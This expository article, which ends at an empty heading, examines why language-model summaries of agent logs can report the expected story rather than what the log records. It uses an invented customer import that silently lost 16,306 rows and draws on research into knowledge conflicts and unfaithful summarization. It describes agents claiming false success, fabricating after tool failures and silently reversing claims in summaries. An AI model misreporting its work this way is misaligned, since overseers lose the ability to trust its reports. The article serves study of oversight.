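# Language-model summaries that report the expected story instead of what a log shows

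## What does it mean for a summary to tell the expected story?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools (such as shell commands, web searches and file edits) and reading each result before it chooses the next step. Agents leave long logs, and people often learn what happened in a run from a summary that a language model wrote. The expected story is the account a reader could have guessed without opening the log. A summary tells the expected story when it describes how a run of that kind usually goes, or what the prompt asked for, even though the log shows something else.

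A log is the machine-made record of a run. A typical entry pairs a tool call, meaning the command and arguments the agent sent, with the result. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, describes agent logs as semi-structured, meaning that the logging software fixes the frame of each entry, such as its type and parent step, while the content is free text that varies with the task. Many logs also hold timestamps and costs, and some hold the model's reasoning. The full sequence of reasoning, tool calls and results is the agent's trajectory. The closing message in which an agent tells its user what it did is a self-report, which is not part of the log in the strict sense because the agent composed it.

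The log of a shell command usually includes an exit status, a number from 0 to 255. GNU's *3.7.5 Exit Status*, a page of the manual for the Bash shell, explains that zero means success and any other value means failure, with some values reserved for specific failures (127 means the shell cannot find the command). However, a program can return 0 after doing only half its work. Programmers also chain commands into pipelines, where each command reads the output of the one before it. GNU's *3.2.3 Pipelines* explains that the shell by default returns only the last command's status, so an import program can crash at the start of a pipeline and the pipeline will still exit with 0 if the last program returns 0.

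Few people read logs in full. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents software for reviewing agent runs and a test of it on a run in which an agent had to write a machine-learning paper. The main agent made 554 tool calls and started 79 sub-agents, and the run generated almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Reviewers' time cannot grow as fast as the logs do. Operators of ordinary software face the same difficulty. They use log summaries to hand a shift to the next engineer on call, write incident reports and quickly get an overview of a system that is having problems, according to *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026). Developers who supervise agents tend to spot-check, according to interviews cited in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026).

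In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve people supervise a web-browsing agent. They concluded that a list of steps detailed enough to expose errors is too long to read, while a high-level summary can hide them. When one participant was ordering a pizza with side dishes, the agent's running account listed three items going into the cart, and the participant believed it, though the cart held only two.

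### Loud and silent failures

A failure is loud if the log contains an explicit error message or a failing status, and silent if it doesn't. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes the simplest silent failure, in which a well-formed response has the HTTP success code 200 but contains a wrong number. The distinction matters for honesty as well as debugging. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that whether agents admit a tool failure depends almost entirely on whether the tool's response signals it.

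In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) sent four nearly identical queries to one web service, filtering by job seniority and company size. With the size range in the vendor's format, "51,200", the service returned 28,417 results. With "51-200", it returned 160,884, the same number as with no size filter, so the server had evidently ignored the filter. A query for "vice_president" instead of the vendor's term, "vp", returned zero results. All four responses had status 200 and no error field.

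Papers use the term "silent failure" differently. Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, also count an agent that wanders off course or repeats itself in loops. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) applies the term to an agent that confidently makes things up after a tool breaks. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) limits it to tool calls that meet three conditions: the call appears successful, the information returned is inadequate for the task, and nobody discloses the limitation to the user or agent downstream. This last definition is convenient for studying summaries because it separates the fault in the run from whatever a model later writes about it.

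Silent failures also differ in how much evidence they leave. Someone who saw only the "51-200" query in a log could not tell that the count was wrong. Other logs contain everything needed to find the fault, but nothing in them marks where it is.

### The customer import

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to import the customer records from an old system, remove duplicates and build a report. Line 212 of the 400-line log shows that the import read 48,210 rows, wrote 31,904 and exited with status 0. No line accounts for the other 16,306 rows, about a third of the total. The step that removes duplicates runs later, on the 31,904 rows already written. That step and every later one succeed.

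A careful reader would find the trouble by subtraction. A sound import obeys an invariant, a relation that must hold if the output is right:

rows read = rows written + rows rejected

The log shows no rejected rows, so the two sides differ by 16,306. That makes line 212 an anomaly, an entry that differs from what a reader would have predicted. The cause is unknown. The program may have dropped rows with malformed dates, run into a size limit, or applied an old filter that excludes closed accounts. If it applied the filter, the only fault is that it did not log the exclusions.

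Something close to this happened in England in 2020, when Public Health England's daily Covid-19 figures left out 15,841 cases between 25 September and 2 October. The agency explained that some files of positive test results had exceeded a maximum size (UKAuthority, *PHE confirms file size issue caused Covid-19 undercounting*). iTnews' *File format fail behind England's COVID case underreporting* traced the limit to an old Excel format that holds 65,536 rows, and cases beyond that limit were not counted.

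Dropping incomplete records can also change the population an analysis describes, as Sun, Yan and colleagues point out in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026). If the import lost the untidy records, the customer report describes only customers whose records were tidy.

### Faithfulness, truth and omission

A summary is faithful when it agrees with its source, whether or not the source is right. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) drew this distinction for news summaries in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. One of their articles was about the Conservative candidate for mayor of London and did not mention the year of the election. A model's summary added "2016", which was correct but not supported by the article, so the addition was true but unfaithful. A summary can also be faithful but false, for example if the import program wrote 30,000 rows but miscounted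 and logged 31,904, and the summary repeats the logged number.

Maynez and colleagues accepted additions from background knowledge if they were true, although over 90% of the additions from outside the article were wrong in the older systems they tested. Accepting true additions is defensible for news but much harder to defend for logs, because general knowledge can't establish what a particular import did on a particular day.

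A summary is unfaithful when it invents content, which the literature often calls hallucination. Maynez and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic when the summary wrongly recombines material from the source, and extrinsic when it adds material the source does not contain. A summary can also omit something the source contains. Every summary omits most of its source, so omission alone is not an error. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of hospital discharge instructions, counts an omission only when the missing information was clinically salient and necessary for safe care. By the same reasoning, a summary of the import should mention the gap at line 212, because the report depends on those rows.

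Omission may well be a more common error than hallucination. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) assessed clinical notes written by language models, with clinicians annotating 12,999 sentences. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* gives the result as a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. The ratio might be different for summaries of agent logs.

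### Four summaries of one run

| Kind of summary | Text | What its reader would wrongly believe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithful | "The import read 48,210 customer rows and wrote 31,904. The log does not account for the other 16,306. The agent then removed duplicates and built the report." | Nothing, though the reader still does not know why the rows are missing |
| Omits the gap | "The agent imported the customer records, removed duplicates and built the report. Every step finished without an error." | The report covers the whole customer base |
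| Explains the gap away | "The agent read 48,210 customer rows, reduced them to 31,904 by removing duplicates and built the report." | A third of the old records were duplicates, and no customer is missing |
| Asserts the opposite | "The agent imported all 48,210 customer records, removed duplicates and built the report." | The new database holds every record, so it is safe to delete the old one |

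The summary that omits the gap misleads readers by letting them assume something false. None of its sentences clearly contradicts line 212, so someone who checked each claim against the log could easily approve it.

Explaining away is probably the worst of these for an attentive reader. Anyone who notices that 31,904 is smaller than 48,210 finds a sensible explanation in the same sentence, the removal of duplicates. Only the order of events in the log shows that this explanation is wrong, because the rows were already missing when the removal of duplicates began. In Maynez and colleagues' terms, this is an intrinsic hallucination, since the log contains both the shortfall and the removal of duplicates but no link between them.

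The flat contradiction is easier to catch because line 212 alone disproves it, but a reader still has to check the log. If the agent had written the contradicted sentence as its self-report, it would be what *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls false success, a claim of completion that the state of the system contradicts.

A summary can also claim more than the log shows. "The import failed and lost 16,306 customers" does this, because a deliberate filter would have produced the same log line.

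Readers have trouble correcting these errors because they tend to share the expectation. When participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study accepted a wrong answer, they often justified it by citing the agent's reasonable process.

### Where the expectation comes from

A model's prior is what it would expect before reading the record. Part of the prior is general knowledge from training, such as that exit status 0 means success and that import programs write the rows they read. The "2016" in the London summary looks like this kind of knowledge. When the text a model is given contradicts something it learned in training, researchers call this a knowledge conflict.

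Another part of the expected story is how such a task usually goes. In data work, row counts often fall because somebody removed duplicates, so "duplicates removed" is usually a good guess when rows are missing, but it is wrong in this case.

A third source of the expected story is the plan or goal in the prompt, which can also supply the summary's wording. The user's request was to import the customer records, remove duplicates and build a report. In the past tense, that request is almost word for word the summary that omits the gap. Models that summarize runs often have the goal in their prompt. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) uses a model to condense the runs of coding agents, and gives it the task description and the benchmark's reference solution along with the agent's steps. The model is instructed to describe observable actions and not to infer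 whether the result is correct. The summary prompt in *GenMem* (2026) also instructs the model to report what the run actually did and not to invent evidence. Both sets of instructions seem intended to reduce the risk of reporting the expected story, but their presence doesn't show that a model follows them.

In the customer import, all three sources lead to the same expectation, which makes the expected story strong. The sources can also conflict. If the user had asked for active customers only, a shortfall would have been the expected result and line 212 would not have been an anomaly. A faithful summary would give the same two counts in either case.

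### Position effects and deception

A model may also miss line 212 because of its position in the log. Language models often use the beginning and end of a long input better than its middle, an effect known as "lost in the middle". *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark for long documents, finds this effect for questions about words and paragraphs, but finds that most models perform best in the middle when they have to restore a missing sentence. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) collects evidence that the shape of the effect varies with the model, input length and task. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) reviews research suggesting that a document's position in the input can also affect whether its content gets into the summary.

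Line 212 of 400 is close to the middle, so a summary that omits the gap could come from either error. Moving the line, or replacing it with an unremarkable one, would help to tell the two apart. Position does not so easily account for a summary that explains the gap away, because that summary uses both counts from line 212. The two errors can also occur together, when a model overlooks a line and reports what it expected instead.

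*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes lying from being wrong. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, made with the intent that the listener accept it as true. The test asks a model about the same fact twice, once under pressure to say something false and once neutrally, and compares the answers. To apply this to the import, suppose a model has written that all records arrived, and someone then asks it neutrally how many rows the import wrote. If it answers 48,210, it has misread the log. If it answers 31,904, it had the right figure available but wrote something else. That could be a lie or careless drafting, because the answer doesn't show whether the model intended to mislead. The test covers only explicit falsehoods, so it can't classify a summary that just doesn't mention the missing records.

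## When a text contradicts what a model believes, which one wins?

Researchers have mostly studied knowledge conflicts with factual questions. They ask a model a question without giving it a source, such as who directed a certain film, to find out what it learned in training. Then they ask again with a passage that gives a different answer, and count how often the model switches. The experiments below measure how strongly a model's prior belief affects its answer when a text plainly contradicts it. None of them involved summarizing a log, and almost none of the wider research involves agents.

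### Two early results that seemed to disagree

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts by swapping names. One passage recorded that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. They changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" and asked whom the US fought in the First World War, and the model still answered Germany. They measured this with a memorization ratio:

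memorization ratio = trained answers / (trained answers + answers taken from the passage)

The ratio excludes answers that match neither source. For a model fine-tuned on a standard set of questions, the ratio was 29.5% on questions from its training data, but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers were not in that data. Larger models relied more on their training. On questions from the training data, the ratio was at least 50% for the largest model, which had 11 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

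Two years later, Xie, Zhang and colleagues found nearly the opposite in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023). They had ChatGPT write a new, fluent passage supporting a different answer, rather than editing an existing passage. When the prompt contained two such passages and none supporting the model's trained answer, ChatGPT kept that answer only 3.7% of the time, GPT-4 8.9% and Google's PaLM 2 15.8%.

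*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) later summarized the disagreement by reporting that models kept the trained answer about 47% of the time in the first study and followed the passage about 96% of the time in the second. The 96% matches ChatGPT's result. The 47% is harder to trace because Longpre and colleagues' ratios vary so much with the model and the questions, so it is best treated as approximate.

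Much of the gap comes from how the researchers made the passages. When Xie and colleagues also tried swapping names in the passages, the newer models tended to keep their original answers too. A swapped passage still contains clues to the original answer. In one of their examples, London replaces Washington D.C. as the capital of the USA, but the sentence still mentions the Washington Monument.

Training also affects how much a model relies on memory. Models that Longpre and colleagues trained with less relevant passages relied on it more. When they added name-swapped passages to the training data, the 29.5% ratio fell to 2.6%. At least in those older models, training was part of the reason they ignored the passage, and different training could undo this.

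Fluent evidence did not always override the trained answer, however. When Xie and colleagues included one passage that supported the trained answer and one that opposed it, GPT-4 kept the trained answer 65.4% of the time. With two opposing passages and one supporting passage, it still did so 50.3% of the time. ChatGPT adopted the opposing answer 56.7% of the time when both answers had a full passage, but only 18.8% of the time when the opposing passage was cut to the bare answer. Shortening the supporting passage in the same way changed almost nothing.

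### One document, a prior commitment, or an instruction

Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher, argues that earlier studies had compared three situations without noticing that they differed. In the first, the model sees a single document. In the second, it also has its own answer to consider, for example because it has already given that answer in the conversation. In the third, the task specifies which source counts.

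The experiment used five models and 9,970 calls, which cost about $110. It drew 450 questions from PopQA, a collection of short factual questions based on Wikidata, and paired each with a false statement. One question was about a little-known film directed by Gus Trikonis, and the false statement named David Nutter as the director.

In the single-document situation, the prompt was the false statement followed by the question. In the commitment situation, the conversation began with the question and the model's own earlier answer. The next message began "New source disagrees", followed by the false statement and the question again. A weaker version used a single message containing "You said", the earlier answer, and then the false statement.

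A separate test used 100 of these questions to compare two wordings of the task. One prompt told the model to answer "Based ONLY on" the document. The other told it to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

| Model | False statement alone | Told what it had said | Own answer already in the conversation | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
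| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |

When given only the false statement, four of the five models adopted it almost every time. When their own answer was also in the conversation, Claude and GPT-5.5 each kept that answer in roughly one case in seven. DeepSeek's rate of adopting the false statement fell the most, although some of that drop may be hedging, since a quarter of its answers in this condition matched neither the statement nor its own answer. Gemini's rate hardly changed. It could resist the statement when told to use its own knowledge, so it seems to defer by default, not because it is unable to do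 otherwise.

Commitment protected well-known facts more than obscure ones. The study sorted the questions into three groups by the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views. With its own answer in the conversation, Claude switched to the false answer 95.3% of the time for the least-viewed group and 71.7% for the most-viewed. The corresponding rates were 94.6% and 71.0% for GPT-5.5, and 84.6% and 53.8% for Llama. (The paper's safety discussion gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts, but the results table lists it as the rate for obscure ones.) In a regression, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of page views cut the odds of switching by 31 to 40%, depending on the model.

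Whether a fact changes over time may also matter. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes tests in which this predicted whether a model would go with the text better than popularity did. Surprisingly, models were less likely to adopt the text's version of a changing fact than of a fixed one. Jeripity Venkata tried a related measure, the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry, and found no effect, perhaps because PopQA consists mostly of facts that don't change.

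The wording of the task had by far the largest effect. Switching between the two instructions changed the rate by 29 to 94 percentage points for the same questions and false statements. When the model had to use its own knowledge, it still adopted false answers less often for more popular facts. Claude did so for 11.8% of the obscure facts and none of the well-known ones.

One person designed, ran and scored the study, and its questions lean heavily towards directors, screenwriters and genres. Some of the false answers were so absurd that a model might reject them without any strong memory of the right answer. For example, one named Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king of about 1800 BCE, as the father of the US senator Rand Paul. Llama rejected 60 of the false statements when it saw them alone. Without those 60 questions, the difference between its results on obscure and well-known facts shrank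 but remained significant. The scoring matched only words of at least six letters, so it may have missed some short surnames.

### What a visible answer does

The prompts in that study leave some doubt about whether commitment explains the result. Only the version with the model's own answer already in the conversation includes the words "New source disagrees". Pointing out the conflict might make a model more careful, whether or not it has committed to an answer.

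Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which of two latitudes belonged to a city. In a second message, they gave it advice, supposedly from another model of known accuracy, and let it answer again. They either left the model's first answer in the conversation or replaced it with "xx", and changed little else.

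Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. When the advice contradicted the first answer, the rates rose to 39.2% with the answer visible and 85.0% with it hidden. GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less often when the first answer was visible. Seeing the first answer raised Gemma's confidence even when the advice was blank and gave it no new information.

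In another test, the model had to pick the even number out of two, and the researchers replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed that wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the visible answer was its own, so it was not simply copying. A model can often correct an earlier statement if it can easily check it, though here it left about a quarter of very obvious errors uncorrected.

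Gemma also overreacted to contrary advice. Kumaran and colleagues compared its changes in confidence with those of an ideal reasoner who weighs the advice by its stated accuracy. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as the ideal reasoner's. When the answer was visible, the figure was 2.0, after adjusting for the boost in confidence from seeing it. A model can therefore give too much weight to both its own earlier words and someone else's, and the outcome depends on which the prompt makes prominent.

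### Competition inside the model

Language models contain many attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier parts of a text to the point where the model is writing. According to *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), Jin and colleagues identified two kinds: memory heads, which mainly help the model recall what it learned in training, and context heads, which mainly help it use the prompt. The division is not strict.

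The tendency isn't very stable either. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) discusses a 2025 finding by Li and colleagues that attention heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes only slightly. Turning a single head up or down may therefore be an unreliable way to weaken the prior. Fouilhé and colleagues also tracked the two competing answers through the layers of each model they tested, and neither answer clearly led until the second half of the layers.

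Whether a model follows the text or its memory depends on the model, the subject and the form of the question. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 models statements such as "The capital of Poland is London", then asked for the capital. Larger models generally favoured memory. Many models also did so when the country was familiar, but familiarity made no difference to the largest model tested. The form of the question could matter more than model size or familiarity. For one model, replacing a plain question with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course" changed how often it relied on memory by 95 percentage points.

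Unrelated text also affected how often models followed the false statement. When Fouilhé and colleagues put about 128 tokens on plant cells between the statement and the question, one older model's rate rose from 29% to 93%, while some newer models' rates fell by as much as 38.8 points. A log has far more text than that between an anomaly and the request for a summary, so applying any single percentage from these studies to logs would be unwise.

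### From encyclopedia facts to logs

Tool-call results are the closest thing to log entries in this research. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) first asked models 542 factual questions without help, then gave them a tool result that the researchers had made either right or wrong. When four small instruction-tuned models had answered correctly without help, they kept their answer against a wrong tool result in only 6.5 to 17.1% of cases. A larger model, with 70 billion parameters, did so in 21%. Annotators read 120 responses that repeated a wrong tool result and found none that mentioned a disagreement.

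The tool-result format itself seems to make some models more likely to repeat a wrong value. When Varlamov and colleagues put the same value in a retrieved passage instead, one model repeated it 35 points less often and another 11 points less often. The other three showed no clear change.

Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2026), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, report that models can still favor memory over a tool's result. In their test, though, the model first answered once from memory and once with tools, then had to resolve the difference with both answers in view. That is closer to weighing a tool result against an answer the model has already committed to than to reading the result on its own.

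If a fresh model gets only the log of the customer import and is asked how many rows the import wrote, it will most likely answer 31,904, whatever it would have guessed without the log. An instruction to use only the log should make that answer even more likely. This is an inference from results on short factual questions, but the results for single documents and for tool results both support it.

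Unlike a fresh reader, an agent summarizing its own run already has its plan in the conversation, and perhaps a remark it made just after line 212 that all the customer records are now in the new database. The log contradicts that remark, but the remark is still in the conversation when the user asks what happened. This resembles the commitment condition, so the agent would probably stick to its earlier account more often than a fresh reader would. A request such as "summarize what you did" also doesn't specify whether to rely on the plan or the log, whereas an instruction to answer "Based ONLY on" the document does specify the source.

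It may also matter who appears to have written the plan. Claude's and GPT-5.5's responses changed little when a user's message told them what they had said, but much more when the answer appeared in the conversation as their own. If the same holds for logs, a second model that receives the whole run as quoted text would be less influenced by the plan than the agent itself. However, the stronger prompt contained extra words, which makes the comparison uncertain, and the study did not test it on agents' runs.

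The rest of the log, including exit status 0 and a series of successful later steps, can also seem to support the expected story. The evidence against it is two numbers on line 212, with no explanation. Xie and colleagues found that models favor whichever answer more passages support, and rarely adopt an opposing answer that is stated without an explanation.

A serious objection to all of this is that a log entry is new information, since the model's training data didn't include how many rows this import would write. In Jeripity Venkata's results, the less well known a fact was, the more easily a document overrode it, so the log should very easily override any expectation about a row count in one private database. The general expectation that import programs write the rows they read may be harder to override, since it must be very common in training data, but line 212 only records an exception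 to that rule.

Research on agents answers part of the objection. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation, where each observation is new. They took 100 cases in which an agent's reasoning ignored what it had just observed, for instance by continuing to search for a knife that was already in view. They tracked what the agent expected by adding a yes-or-no question at three points and comparing the model's probabilities for the two answers.

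Before acting, the agents favoured neither the right answer nor the wrong one. After acting, but before seeing the result, they strongly expected the wrong one. The observation shifted them slightly towards the truth, but they still favoured the wrong answer. When Wang and colleagues added a plain description of the true state, the agents' expectations became correct and they completed more tasks. So an expectation formed during a run can persist despite contrary evidence, even when it isn't based on an encyclopedia fact. These results don't show how often this happens, because the researchers deliberately chose cases where the agent had ignored an observation.

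In ordinary use, models may also reject a text less often than these experiments suggest. Augenstein reports that datasets with invented conflicts exaggerate this rate, and that such conflicts are rare in the documents a search returns. But her group found that models are less faithful to long texts, and agent logs are very long.

When asked who directed a film, the model has to choose between two names. A summary of the import with the missing customers doesn't have to include a row count, so the model can leave out the 16,306 rows without choosing between the log and its expectation. Experiments that ask for a summary can detect this kind of omission, but question-answering experiments can't.

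## Do models summarize faithfully a source that defies their expectations?

The first experiments on this question used news stories. In 2021 CNN reported that President Joe Biden had signed executive orders to speed up Covid-19 vaccination. PEGASUS, a summarization model whose training data stopped before 2020, wrote that "Vice President Joe Biden" had signed them. *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2023) looked for this error in summaries of BBC and CNN articles about political offices that had changed hands since the training data ended. It found an outdated fact in 39.81% of PEGASUS's summaries of the newer BBC articles and in 3.94% of its summaries of the newer CNN articles.

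The summarization examples PEGASUS was trained on probably explain much of the difference. The BBC examples often name people whom the article never mentions, so imitating them taught PEGASUS to supply names from memory. The CNN examples mostly reuse the article's wording. A second model, trained on the BBC examples without general pre-training, still wrote outdated facts in 33.33% of its summaries. When the BBC reported in 2020 on Boris Johnson's response to the coronavirus, PEGASUS attributed the response to "Prime Minister David Cameron", a title and name that often occurred together in the examples.

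Song, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models*, created conflicts with the models' expectations by replacing one name throughout an article. In a story about a Canadian woman arrested for insulting the president of Turkey, they changed "Turkey" to "Portballintrae", a village in Northern Ireland. The summaries from all four existing methods they tried still named Turkey. In one, she was arrested in Turkey for insulting the president of "the Portballintrae province". The article still mentioned President Erdogan, a leftover clue like those in the name-swapped passages used in question answering.

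Methods that made summaries of ordinary articles more faithful did not reliably help with altered ones. Song and colleagues measured how far the probability of the correct name fell when they swapped the name in an article for another. For PEGASUS on BBC articles, it fell by 0.734. A popular method for improving faithfulness only reduced that drop to 0.727, while adding altered articles to the training data reduced it to 0.132. The researchers deliberately tested on hard articles, choosing those where a swap most affected the underlying language model.

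Both studies used small models trained to summarize on a single news collection, and Song and colleagues left large language models for later work. Large language models are far more faithful to ordinary documents. In the study described next, each of the 22 models faithfully summarized at least 94% of the documents whose claims it could be expected to agree with. The remaining error is selective, and measuring it requires comparing sources that the model agrees with to sources that it doesn't.

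### Changing one claim in a document

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that differ only in one claim, such as "The Earth orbits around the Sun" in one and "The Sun orbits around the Earth" in the other. The documents average 264 words and present the claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. Unlike the story about Turkey, they have no other details that could give away the original claim.

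The models had to summarize each document in one sentence. The measure, which the researchers call FaithGap, is a subtraction:

faithfulness gap = % of agreeable documents summarized faithfully − % of disagreeable documents summarized faithfully

A model whose summaries are equally unfaithful to both kinds of document has a gap of zero. When they wrote the pairs, the researchers decided which claims counted as agreeable, so the labels reflect what a typical model would treat as true rather than each model's own answers.

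All 22 models summarized agreeable documents faithfully more often than disagreeable ones, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, with faithful summaries for 99.0% of the agreeable documents and 66.7% of the disagreeable ones. An early training version of Tulu-3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, had the smallest, at 94.5% and 90.7%. Another language model judged whether each summary was faithful, and the majority of five human annotators agreed with it on all 100 summaries in a sample.

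### Eight ways to treat an unwelcome claim

Zahraei and colleagues sorted the summaries into eight behaviours and counted the first two as faithful. The examples below are invented, and all describe a document in which a study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth.

| Behaviour | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Faithful report | "A large study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth." |
| Open disclaimer | "A large study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. [Note: this contradicts established astronomy.]" |
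| Hedging | "A document claims that the Sun orbits the Earth." |
| Editorial label | "A large study falsely concluded that the Sun orbits the Earth." |
| Appended correction | "A large study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. However, the Earth orbits the Sun." |
| Reframing | "In this parody of a research report, the Sun orbits the Earth." |
| Refusal | "I can't summarize this document." |
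| Silent reversal | "A large study confirmed that the Earth orbits the Sun." |

An open disclaimer differs only slightly from an appended correction. Readers can tell that a disclaimer comes from the model because it is separate from the summary, but they could mistake a correction that runs on from the summary for part of the document's content.

Silent reversal is the most misleading kind of unfaithful response, because the reader is told the opposite of what the document said and has no reason to check. Models with similar gaps can differ greatly in how often they do this. One version of Tulu-3 with 70 billion parameters had a gap of 31.2 points, close to Claude Sonnet's, and silently reversed 46.9% of documents with dangerous or prejudiced claims. Claude Sonnet reversed only 1.3% of these documents but refused to summarize 46.6%, and refusals made up more than half of all its unfaithful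 responses. A reader who gets a refusal can see that the model failed and can still open the document.

### Should a summary correct its source?

One could argue that the models are right not to summarize these documents faithfully. Some of the documents conclude that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs, or that Covid-19 vaccines permanently alter human DNA. Reporting either conclusion faithfully would give dangerous advice the apparent authority of a large study.

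Zahraei and colleagues answer that asking a model to report a document's claims is different from asking it for advice. They accept that a model should intervene when someone asks whether to drink bleach. A model can also object when asked for a summary, since a summary with an open disclaimer still counts as faithful. They reject changing the claim without telling the reader. A doctor who wants to know what patients are reading in a leaflet gets the wrong answer if the model has corrected the leaflet without saying so.

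This answer works well for reversals but less well for refusals, which are as open as a disclaimer but still count as unfaithful. Claude Sonnet was faithful to 87.5% of the documents containing health and science misinformation, but to only 25.2% of those containing social stereotypes. Its gap, the largest recorded, therefore comes mostly from declining to restate prejudice, which many people would think is right.

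In a summary of the customer import, the equivalent of an open disclaimer would be "The log records 31,904 rows written, which is fewer than one would expect." Readers can easily tell the log's figure from the model's doubt about it.

### Changed facts and mathematics

Logs rarely contain dangerous advice or stereotypes, so the headline figures are a poor guide to how faithfully models summarize them. The study's documents most like logs are 52 pairs with a changed fact and 196 with a changed piece of mathematics. One of the mathematical documents gives the integral of x² from 1 to 4 as 5, when it is 21. A model that works out the integral might write 21 in its summary, much as a model summarizing the import might write the row count it expected.

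The average gap across all 22 models was 16.8 points for facts and mathematics and 30.7 for dangerous or prejudiced claims. The table shows the gaps, in percentage points, for seven models. The last two columns give the share of changed documents each model summarized faithfully.

| Model | Gap: dangerous or prejudiced claims | Gap: facts and mathematics | Gap: contested questions | Changed facts, % faithful | Changed mathematics, % faithful |
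| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.0 | 32.7 | −0.3 | 73.1 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4o | 39.6 | 15.7 | 0.3 | 73.1 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.5 | 13.7 | 0.3 | 80.8 | 86.7 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 44.3 | 29.9 | 0.3 | 44.2 | 69.9 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 64.8 | 19.4 | −0.9 | 55.8 | 82.1 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 37.0 | 23.8 | −1.3 | 57.7 | 75.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 18.9 | 18.6 | 2.6 | 88.5 | 78.1 |

Llama summarized fewer than half of the changed facts faithfully, though there were only 52 documents, so each one moves that figure by about two points. Most of the unfaithful summaries in this group gave some sign of disagreement. Claude Sonnet's most common fault was appending a correction, which it did for 23.4% of the changed facts and mathematics. GPT-4o silently reversed 6.5% of them, and the version of Tulu-3 that reversed nearly half of the dangerous or prejudiced claims silently reversed 10.9%.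 For someone who relies on summaries of logs, these silent reversals matter more than the gap, because the reader can't see the error.

The gap remained when Zahraei and colleagues asked what each study had concluded and instructed the models to report only what the document says. It averaged 9.5 points for facts and mathematics across 19 open models, and 13.2 points when the models were asked whether the document supported the claim. By contrast, the models Jeripity Venkata tested always gave the document's false answer under such an instruction. This is probably because his questions were mostly on subjects like film directors, where models have much weaker expectations than they do about the Earth orbiting the Sun.

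### When the model has no firm belief

The third group of documents dealt with contested political, historical and scientific questions, such as whether the multiverse is a proper scientific hypothesis. The average gap was −0.4 points, and every model's gap was within 5 points of zero. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that a model overrides a document only when it has a confident belief.

The grouping is imperfect because it includes the claim that accounts of the Armenian genocide are exaggerated for political purposes, about which models surely have a firm view. On a truly open question, the label "disagreeable" is also somewhat arbitrary, and errors in opposite directions could cancel out. There can't be many such errors, however, because every model was faithful to at least 86.6% of the documents on the supposedly disagreeable side.

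This result supports the objection that a model should follow a log entry over its expectations because the entry is new information. However, the paired documents don't test whether a model can misreport the details of an unfamiliar text because of a general expectation, such as that a program that exits with status 0 has done its job.

### Larger models and preference training

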